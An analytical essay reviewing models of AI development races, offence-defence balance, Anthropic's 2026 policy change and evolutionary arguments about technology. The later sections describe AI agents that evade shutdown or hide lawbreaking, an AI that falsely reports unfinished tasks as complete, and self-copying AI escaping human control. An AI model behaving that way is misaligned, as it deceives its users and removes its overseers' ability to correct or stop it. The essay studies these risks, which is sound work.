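*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

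The affordance here is the ability to get ahead by skipping precautions, and its importance depends on how much the teams' skills vary (*μ*). When *μ* is small, a team can overtake its rivals by taking slightly fewer precautions, but when *μ* is large, skill usually decides the race and skipping precautions gains little.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and one of them lowers its level by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with a probability of 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

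*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and this is the equilibrium, except that teams choose full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, but it still gains just as much from cutting corners. The table gives the chance of a disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
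| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know they are weak take more risks to make up for it. If every team knows everybody's capability, the most capable team wins, but it takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

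Extra teams don't always increase the risk, though. Suppose each team knows only its own capability and *e* is 0.5. Going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 19% to 44% if *μ* is 2, but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% if *μ* is 6. Only weak teams take risks in this second case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model also implies that AI tools that speed up AI research affect the risk of disaster by changing the gaps in capability between teams. If a coding assistant adds the same amount to every team's capability, the gaps and the risk stay the same. If it doubles every team's capability, the gaps widen and the risk falls. For five teams that don't know their own or each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20%. A tool that mainly helped the weaker teams catch up would narrow the gaps and raise the risk.

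These results depend on the assumption that safety work always slows a team down. That is reasonable for a long series of tests before release, but some safety work also makes a product more useful, and a team that skipped it might fall behind. Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose only once, so no team can slow down after seeing a rival do so.

### When safer technology raises the total risk

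*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race in which making a technology safer can increase the danger from it. Two states compete to use a new military technology, and both gradually learn more about it. At any time, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The affordance is the list of versions available to each state, each with its own chance of success and of disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1, so each would rather lose than cause a disaster.

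Suppose researchers make the most powerful version safer. If the states don't change their behaviour, the total risk falls. But a state that was waiting, or using the weaker version, may now decide that the powerful one is safe enough to use. This is called risk compensation, and it can spread in a race because one state's bolder choice puts pressure on the other.

Stafford and colleagues work through a case in which *e* is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. The states change their behaviour when the risk of using the most powerful version passes about 20%, and again at about 17%. With their other numbers, the total risk is roughly as follows.

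| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 15% | Both always use their most powerful version | 16% |

An improvement from 22% to 15% therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely. Even if researchers got the risk down to 6%, the total risk of disaster would be about 6%, still higher than before they started. These figures assume the states settle on the safest available equilibrium, so the result doesn't depend on assuming they coordinate badly.

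The reversal happens only if the states were already being careful. When enmity is high, both may already be using their most powerful versions, and then any safety improvement reduces the total risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. Enmity is also the only major quantity in the model whose effect on risk never changes direction, since more enmity either increases the risk or leaves it unchanged.

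Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model by Trager, Dafoe and three colleagues. In that model, companies that learn how to make their systems safer may use the improvement to build more capable systems, which can cancel out the safety benefit. Once companies reach a level of performance that is too expensive to exceed, further safety improvements reduce risk. According to a footnote, a net increase in risk is possible but requires quite restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice.

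Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, find the reversal for a wide range of values. One likely reason is that their states have at most three options until someone masters the technology, so a small safety improvement can cause a large change in behaviour. Competitors who can adjust their risks gradually would probably respond more gradually too. I think risk compensation will quite likely offset part of the benefit of AI safety research, but the case for a net increase in risk is much weaker.

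*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a state that is behind holds back until it catches up when enmity is moderate or it has little chance of winning. A close race is then more dangerous than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the state has a reasonable chance of winning, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. Export controls that keep a rival behind could therefore increase or reduce the risk.

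*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that laggards act recklessly. It is less clear how closely such games resemble a race with a shared danger. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a similar experiment that compares people with language models, an unsafe move takes a company 1.5 steps forward instead of one but adds to its risk of a setback, which only a winner can suffer. Players who take unsafe steps are risking their own prize, so we may learn little from their choices about how willing they would be to endanger everyone.

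### The security dilemma

States may also threaten each other when they are only trying to protect themselves. If one country builds up its army because it fears an attack, its neighbour becomes less safe and may build up its own army in response. Both may then spend more without feeling any safer. This is the security dilemma, and the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of it in 1978.

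Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending. A state that can easily defend itself can wait to see what its neighbour does, but not if it expects to lose whatever it doesn't seize first. The affordance here is the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker gets for its investment compared with a defender. Jervis also assumed that states can't be sure of each other's intentions. If they could be, two peaceful neighbours would have no reason to fear each other's weapons.

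Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between offence and defence can change with how much both sides invest, even if the technology stays the same. Writers often treat the balance as a fixed feature of a period's technology, for example when they say that machine guns favoured defence. The effect of investment matters for AI because software is cheap to copy, so AI may greatly increase how much of an existing activity each side can do.

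Their clearest example is the search for flaws in software. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender doesn't, because the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. If both make the same effort, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share of these that the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
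|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Now suppose an attack is worth attempting only if the attacker expects to have at least two usable flaws. An AI tool that makes flaws easier to find, raising both sides' effort from 2 to 5, creates an incentive to attack. A better tool that raises both sides' effort by the same amount again, from 5 to 8, removes that incentive.

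The same reversal can happen in a ground war. When armies are small, an attacker can concentrate its troops where the enemy line is thin, but once both armies are large enough, the defender can hold the whole line. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. France hadn't extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, so if both countries had been able to spend twice as much, the defence might have done better.

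The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack. Suppose 100 missiles attack a ship, and the defender fires one interceptor at each, with a 70% chance of hitting it. On average, 30 missiles get through. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 300 get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that interceptors could ever cover a ship completely, so they expect growth on both sides to keep favouring the attacker. Swarms of drones might be different, because defending drones can hover around a target and take on several attackers in turn.

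Software may not reach the last row of the table either, because the example assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If programmers add flaws as fast as AI tools find the old ones, the attacker will always have some to use. But if both sides use similar tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous.

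Even if we knew whether a technology favoured offence or defence, we wouldn't know whether it would make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one. With a moderate offensive advantage, states need a lot of weapons to deter attacks, and wars are large when they happen. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging. In this model, a technology that helps attackers could make states better off if the balance already favoured offence moderately.

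Critics also complain that the balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, reply by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. This definition is usable for invasions, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's point implies that a ratio measured at one level of spending may not hold once spending changes.

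### Models from 2025 and 2026

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams race because each hopes to gain from it. In more recent models, competitors may race even if they expect the race to leave them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and a catastrophe would harm every firm, including those that stayed out of the race.

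A small example shows why a firm might join such a race. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and its rivals' race creates a 20% chance of one. If the firm stays out, it loses 20 on average. If it joins, the chance rises to 22%, but the firm also gets a 50% chance of a prize worth 10, so its average loss is 17. That is still a heavy loss, but it is smaller than 20. UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, suggests that this may explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. Such leaders might also think that their own company is safer than its rivals.

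*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for two states, which may deploy AGI early even when doing so has a negative expected value. The paper assumes that the states are identical and that both learn about safety at a fixed rate that spending can't change. A state that could buy extra safety might have less reason to deploy early.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market. The effect on risk reverses at the critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to be worse off for it. According to UChicago Harris, more resources may make firms safer when there are few competitors, because they then have enough to pursue both speed and safety. Restricting computer chips could therefore reduce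 the risk in one market and increase it in another.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of it. Suppose the firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety knowledge. Both would then be better off keeping pace if being ahead carried a constant risk of disaster of more than 5% a year.

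Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which firms respond to the current situation and not to past behaviour. They find that racing is the only such equilibrium if the danger is low, and that firms restrain themselves if it is high. Both outcomes are possible in between. In their model, the danger depends only on whichever firm is ahead, so a leader that pauses can reduce it until its rival catches up. A more dangerous technology could therefore lead to a safer race, at least if firms judge the danger correctly.

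Fudenberg and Koh also reverse two of the earlier results. They find that faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues it can encourage recklessness. They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices, while Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance made teams safer. The second disagreement probably comes from timing. If firms choose only once, knowing more about a rival only helps them decide how many corners to cut, but if they can respond, it also helps them detect a rival that speeds up.

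*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It models three AI companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research into more capable AI. The affordance is AI's help with AI research, which the model represents as a tenfold rise in research productivity between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get from the first to the second in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule made them all devote the same share of computing power to research, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

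Gan identifies two reasons for the companies' haste. Each company bears only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to reach the commercial prize before the others. When Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk disappears. The contest explains 65% of that difference on average across both orders of removal.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes such inputs as judgements rather than estimates. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. This assumes that the contest causes all the haste that the other motives can't explain. If companies hurry because they underestimate the danger, the calculation would still count that haste as rivalry.

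Researchers also disagree about whether countries are in a prisoner's dilemma at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the danger to the country that races, that the benefits of winning may be overestimated, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a country could do best by holding back as long as its rival also does. The disagreement is partly about facts that a payoff table can't settle, such as how much danger racing adds.

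### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI company, changed its safety policy and gave competition as one of its reasons. It had adopted the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that unconditional promise.

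Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further considerations:

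- Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed one of the policy's capability thresholds.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- A single company might find the strictest protections impossible to put in place. For example, a RAND report had called its highest standard for protecting models from theft "currently not possible".

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

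Many critics concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business. He thinks the Wall Street Journal's explanation, competitive pressure, leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong".

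The new policy still contains conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can. But it makes no promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival.

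Competitors in the models behave quite similarly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best team takes more precautions when it has a larger lead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader may pause until its rival catches up. The promise to match careful competitors treats safety as a strategic complement, since one company's precautions give another a reason to take more. The policy is therefore good evidence that at least one developer thinks about its choices roughly as these models assume.

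It is much weaker evidence that competition caused the change. A promise to pause is easy to keep until a company is close to having to pause, so Anthropic might have abandoned this one as its models improved even if competition had stayed the same. A company with no rivals might also drop a promise that it couldn't fulfil. And any company that wants to loosen a policy has a reason to blame its competitors. Separating these explanations would require comparing Anthropic with companies that faced less competition.

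The old policy's history also doesn't fit a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic adopted it while it already had competitors. Within months, according to the company, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had introduced broadly similar frameworks, and Anthropic was later able to put one set of stricter protections in place without an unreasonable burden. Rivalry and voluntary commitments therefore coexisted for more than two years. This is consistent with a threshold above which a commitment becomes too burdensome to keep, but we can't locate that threshold from one company's decision.

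We also can't tell from the decision how much the promise was achieving. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that credibly commits to going slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's calculation, rivals slow down only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy because of its rivals' behaviour, so nobody observed how they would have responded to a pause.

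### One policy, three predictions

On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

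If the audits also show each company how far its rivals have got, the race could become more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, since a leader that knows its lead is small takes few precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same information would make restraint easier to sustain, because a company couldn't secretly get ahead. All three predictions follow from their assumptions, so we can't choose between them with more mathematics.

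We would need to know how much speed a company gains by skipping precautions and how quickly it reacts when a rival speeds up or slows down. Nobody has measured either for the leading AI companies, and nobody has measured the enmity between states or the chance of a disaster. The speed gain should be the easiest of these to estimate, because companies presumably keep records of how long safety tests delay their releases. The chance of a disaster is much harder to estimate because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model it determines whether the companies race at all.

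## The evolutionary answer: competition favours those who adopt

Unlike game theorists, evolutionary theorists don't always need to know how each company or state would respond to its rivals. Selection works even if none of them responds, as when the careful firms in the earlier example went bankrupt.

The American economist Armen Alchian gave the classic version of this idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that managers who can't foresee the results of their decisions can't maximise profit, even if they want to, but that economists can still predict which kinds of firm will survive. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road it was could predict where the traffic would be without knowing the travellers' reasons. If the petrol were moved to another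 road, the travellers stranded there could start moving again, and the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveller had changed route.

A new affordance can have the same effect as moving the petrol. Suppose a few accountancy firms have always automated whatever they could, at a small loss, because their owners like gadgets. Once AI tools become good enough to do the work, these firms start to grow faster than the rest. An observer might conclude that accountants had responded to an incentive, even though these firms had not changed their approach.

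In Alchian's argument, a firm survives by making some profit, not the largest possible profit, so the winning method only has to be better than the methods its rivals happen to use. The argument also doesn't guarantee that any firm will survive, because they all fail if none adopts a profitable method.

### Dafoe's mechanism for technological determinism

Allan Dafoe applied this kind of reasoning to whole societies in *On Technological Determinism* (*Science, Technology, & Human Values*, 2015). Critics mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss a claim, but Dafoe uses it for a family of claims that emphasise how much technology develops independently of anyone's wishes and how much it shapes society. Such claims have often lacked a mechanism. People invent machines, buy them and sometimes refuse them, so it is unclear how a machine could force a society to do anything.

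Dafoe proposes military and economic competition as the mechanism, and calls the theory military–economic adaptationism. Societies can combine technology and social organisation in many ways, but some combinations produce more wealth and stronger armies than others, so competition limits which ones last.

Suppose 100 villages of equal size each debate whether to adopt a heavy plough. Sixty refuse, some for religious reasons and some because the old plough suits them, and no village ever reconsiders. The 40 that accept can feed more children, so their population grows by 10% per generation while the others' stays level. After 25 generations, about 88% of people live in villages that use the heavy plough, even though most villages rejected it.

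As in the workshop example of Misa's point about scale, any one debate could have gone either way. But the pattern among the workshops was just the average of the local results, whereas here competition produces a pattern that most of the groups voted against.

Dafoe's main scope condition is that determinism holds at a large scale. The mechanism also implies three others. Competition has to be strong enough to hurt groups that refuse the technology. The technology has to make a real difference to wealth or military power, as a plough might but a new kind of flute wouldn't. The competition also has to last long enough for that difference to show.

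Dafoe treats his theory as one case of a more general theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which can also cover constructivist explanations of how people shape technology. Selection can depend on social preferences, as when cyclists' tastes decide which bicycle designs survive, or on military strength, as in war. The general theory is so flexible that almost any outcome would fit it. His military and economic version is easier to test because it implies that technology should vary more between societies where competition is weaker.

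Japan seems to fit this explanation. The Tokugawa shoguns kept the country largely at peace for more than two centuries, and its firearms changed little in that time. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a conscript army, railways and modern shipyards. But Japan changed without being conquered, because its leaders saw what Western powers had done elsewhere and decided to copy them. The case is good evidence that competition can override a society's earlier choice, but not that it can do so without anybody noticing.

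A way of life can also spread without being good for the people who live it. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farmland could feed far more people than the same area of forest, and farmers eventually took over most of the land they could use.

### How fast a practice spreads

Let *p* be the adopters' share of a population at the start, and let *w* be how much they grow in each period relative to everyone else. If adopters grow by 10% while the others stay the same size, *w* is 1.1. Each period multiplies the ratio of adopters to others by *w*, so after *t* periods the ratio is

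*wᵗ* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If adopters start with 10% of a market, the ratio of their share to everyone else's is 1 to 9. They have half the market when that ratio is 1 to 1, so *wᵗ* has to equal 9. This takes about 23 periods if they have a 10% advantage, and just over three if they double in size each period while the others stay the same size. The table also covers other starting points.

| Adopters' share at the start | Periods to reach half, 10% advantage | Periods to reach half, doubling |
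|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 72 | 10 |
| 1% | 48 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 23 | 3.2 |

Speed matters because an advantage may not last. If a new law or a better tool ends a 10% advantage after five periods, adopters who started with 10% of the market will have reached only about 15%. The length of a period varies, from a human generation for villages to perhaps a week for software.

Selection also needs variation. A 10% advantage raises the adopters' share by 2.4 percentage points in one period when half the population has adopted, but by only 0.1 points when 1% has. When everybody or nobody has adopted, selection can't change the share.

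Copying also has to be fairly faithful. Suppose 5% of adopters lose the practice in each period, perhaps because the people who understood it leave. Adopters with a 10% advantage will never get past 45% of the population. If 10% lose it each period, 100 adopters grow to 110 and then fall to 99, so the practice dies out despite its advantage.

The population geneticist George Price put growth and copying into one equation in 1970. The change in the average value of a trait from one period to the next is

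Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is a member's trait (1 for an adopter, 0 for anyone else), *w* is the member's growth, *w̄* is the average growth, and Δ*z* is the change in the trait from one version of the member to the next. The covariance measures whether members with the trait grow faster. The other term measures how much of the trait they lose in copying. When half the population has adopted and 5% of adopters lose the practice, faster growth adds 2.4 percentage points to the adopters' share and poor copying removes 2.6, so the share falls slightly. Because nothing in the equation is specific to genes, theorists can apply it to firms, ideas and software.

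The evolutionary answer does depend on growth rates, though, and these may change as a practice spreads. If adopters grow by taking customers from non-adopters, their advantage will shrink as fewer non-adopters remain. Suppose the advantage is nearly 10% when hardly anybody has adopted, 5% when half have, and close to zero when almost everybody has. Getting from 10% of the market to half then takes more than 30 periods, and getting from half to 90% takes more than 100. With a constant 10% advantage, each would take 23. A researcher who measured the advantage of the first few adopters correctly and assumed it would last would therefore predict that the practice would spread faster than it does.

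Selection also depends only on relative growth. If careful firms shrink by 15% a year and reckless firms by 5%, the reckless firms' share of the industry will rise from a tenth to about half in 20 years, while the industry as a whole shrinks by 93%.

### Affordances as a selection pressure

The ecological psychologist Edward Reed came closest to building selection into affordance theory. In *Encountering the World* (1996), he treated affordances as resources and argued that their availability exerts selection pressure on how animals behave. A shore covered in mussels, for instance, favours birds that can open shells. Gibson described what such a shore offers one bird, but Reed's idea also implies that the skill will spread through the flock if it helps birds survive and their young inherit or learn it.

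Reed's claim partly answers the charge that affordance theory can't explain aggregation, but most affordances don't affect who survives. A telephone affords throwing, for example, but being good at throwing one gives no competitive advantage. To explain how an affordance changes the population, a researcher would still have to find out how much faster the actors who use it grow.

Biologists who study niche construction, such as John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman, argue that animals change the environments they adapt to. Beavers build dams and then live in the ponds the dams create. People who kept cattle made milk available to adults, which favoured adults who could digest it. Rob Withagen and Margot van Wermeskerken drew on this work in 2010 to criticise Reed's account, arguing that animals create and destroy affordances as well as adapting to them.

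This criticism seems right for technology. The first shops to sell online gave delivery companies a reason to build depots, which made selling online easier for later shops. An analyst who measured the advantage of selling online at the start would therefore have underestimated the later advantage. But people who can change what competition rewards may also be able to change it on purpose.

### Hendrycks on selfish AI

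In the village example, selection acts on the people who use a technology. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same logic to AI systems themselves. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and his argument has six steps:

1. AI agents will differ from each other.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of agent will spread more than others.
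4. Competition between companies and between states will make this selection strong enough to override what developers intend.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
6. The most influential AI agents will therefore be selfish, and people may lose control of them.

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: variation, resemblance and unequal spread. AI agents probably meet them. An army, a bank and a student want different things from an agent, so developers and users will adapt agents in different ways. Developers also reuse code, training data and designs, so each generation resembles the last. Hendrycks writes that any amount of resemblance is enough. It is enough for selection to occur, but poor copying can still stop a useful trait from spreading very far, as the example of the 5% loss showed. Hendrycks accepts that the strength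 of selection is still an open question, and expects selection to be strong if agents adapt quickly, vary a lot and face intense competition.

His evidence that competition erodes safety comes from the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. They understood much less about how AlphaZero chose its moves, but it played better and could learn other games. Developers of language models then found that their systems had abilities nobody had planned. This history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will become selfish, because an opaque system may still do what its users want.

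Hendrycks argues, partly by example, that competition favours selfishness. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. An AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it may earn more for its owner. A company is also more likely to keep an agent it depends on for its daily operations than one that is easy to switch off.

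He defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. So is an addictive product, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, describes a "survival of the most addictive". This broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming. A translation program that replaces translators is selfish by this definition, yet anybody might still be able to switch it off.

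Hendrycks considers whether the usual explanations for why animals help each other would also protect people from AI. Animals return favours, but an AI far more capable than any human would have little to gain from ours. They help relatives, but an AI's closest relatives would be other AIs. Groups of helpful animals can outcompete groups of selfish ones, but a group of AIs might do better without any humans in it. If AI becomes that capable, these replies are convincing, but they show only that AIs wouldn't be kind to us for the reasons animals are kind to each other. Whether developers could make them kind in some other way remains open.

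### Breeding and running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that developers could direct the selection of AI systems. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, and breeders have made most dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from having puppies. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, which nobody directs.

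They consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. That doesn't make AI safe, since an army could breed an AI weapon to be as lethal as possible, just as people have bred dogs to fight. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that even hostile states wouldn't want an AI that might turn on its makers.

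*Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, made a similar objection earlier. It criticised Hendrycks for offering no formal model, although biology and economics have many, and pointed out that people recommend the AIs that please them. Any model should include this, at least for the early period.

Hendrycks partly anticipated these objections in an appendix. He argues that people may be nominally free to choose whichever AI they like, but a company that has to keep up with its rivals will choose the most competitive one, so he sees little point in separating artificial selection from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread, and they seem to be right. Even under fierce competition, customers who want an obedient assistant favour different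 traits than predators in a jungle do.

But breeders can select only for what they can see, as Darwin noted in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Suppose one AI system completes 80 of every 100 tasks and admits that it failed the rest. Another completes 75 and falsely reports a further 15 as complete. A customer who catches none of the false reports will think that the second system completed 90. She will prefer the honest system only if she catches more than two thirds of them. Customers may therefore all hate false reports and still help spread the system that makes them.

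Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that hides its selfishness, but they object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the argument would be circular. This is a fair reply if the AI is following a plan to deceive. But the system in the example doesn't need a plan, because training only has to produce some systems that overstate their results, and customers can then spread those systems by choosing them. Boudry and Friederich would also ask why designers wouldn't notice the fault over many generations and correct it. Perhaps they would, so the case for selfish AI depends heavily on how good the designers' tests are.

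The two sides largely agree about AI that escapes human control. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs which copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources would be very dangerous, and compare this to domestic animals going feral. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 article by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an AI could pass on improvements it had acquired during its life, and could improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations. The three scientists want reproduction to stay under complete, centralised human control.

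In a response for Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts the distinction but argues that the dangerous scenario is further away than the three scientists suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle supports taking such measures now, but it doesn't show how close the danger is.

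In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds that regulators can use to decide when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. One possible measure, borrowed from the study of epidemics, is the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy of an AI makes before somebody deletes it. If that number is 0.9, 100 copies will dwindle to about 35 after ten rounds. If it is 1.1, there will be about 259. Faster deletion could therefore keep such a population from growing even if nobody could prevent every escape.

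### Penrose and Winter on firms

Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's biological analogy in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Animals compete because they have more young than can survive, whereas new firms appear because people hope to make money from them. Penrose concluded that Alchian needed human motives to explain why firms compete at all, even though he had claimed to do without them. She also pointed out that firms plan and can change their surroundings as well as adapt to them.

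Alchian replied that his theory didn't depend on biology, which he had used only to explain it. This answers the complaint about the analogy but not the one about motives, because selection among firms can't start unless some people want profit. Those people don't have to know how to maximise it, though, so Alchian's theory still assumes much less about them than most economic theories do.

Sidney Winter found a different gap in 1964. Selection can make a method common only if the firms that succeed with it keep using it and also grow. A firm that picks a new method every year may do very well one year but not carry that year's method into the next. A profitable family firm may spend its profits on the family instead of expanding. Winter later helped to fill this gap in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), where he and Richard Nelson argued that firms have routines, which are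 habits of working that persist from year to year and play much the same role as genes. It is hard to guess how well a routine for using AI would persist, since the tools change so quickly.

### Few competitors and fewer deaths

Selection favours adopters more reliably in large populations, because luck can outweigh a real advantage when there are only a few competitors. In a standard model from population genetics, one randomly chosen firm closes at each step and a copy of some firm replaces it. Suppose each adopter is 10% more likely to be copied than each non-adopter. If 100 of 1,000 firms are adopters at the start, adopters will almost certainly take over eventually. If there are only ten firms and one is an adopter, the chance is about 15%, compared with 10% if adopting gave no advantage.

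Only a handful of laboratories lead in AI, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. One laboratory may do well because it released its models early, but it may also have a rich investor or a brilliant chief scientist. With so few cases, we can't easily tell which trait led to its success. Selection could still be strong among the thousands of firms that use AI, or among the many versions of an agent.

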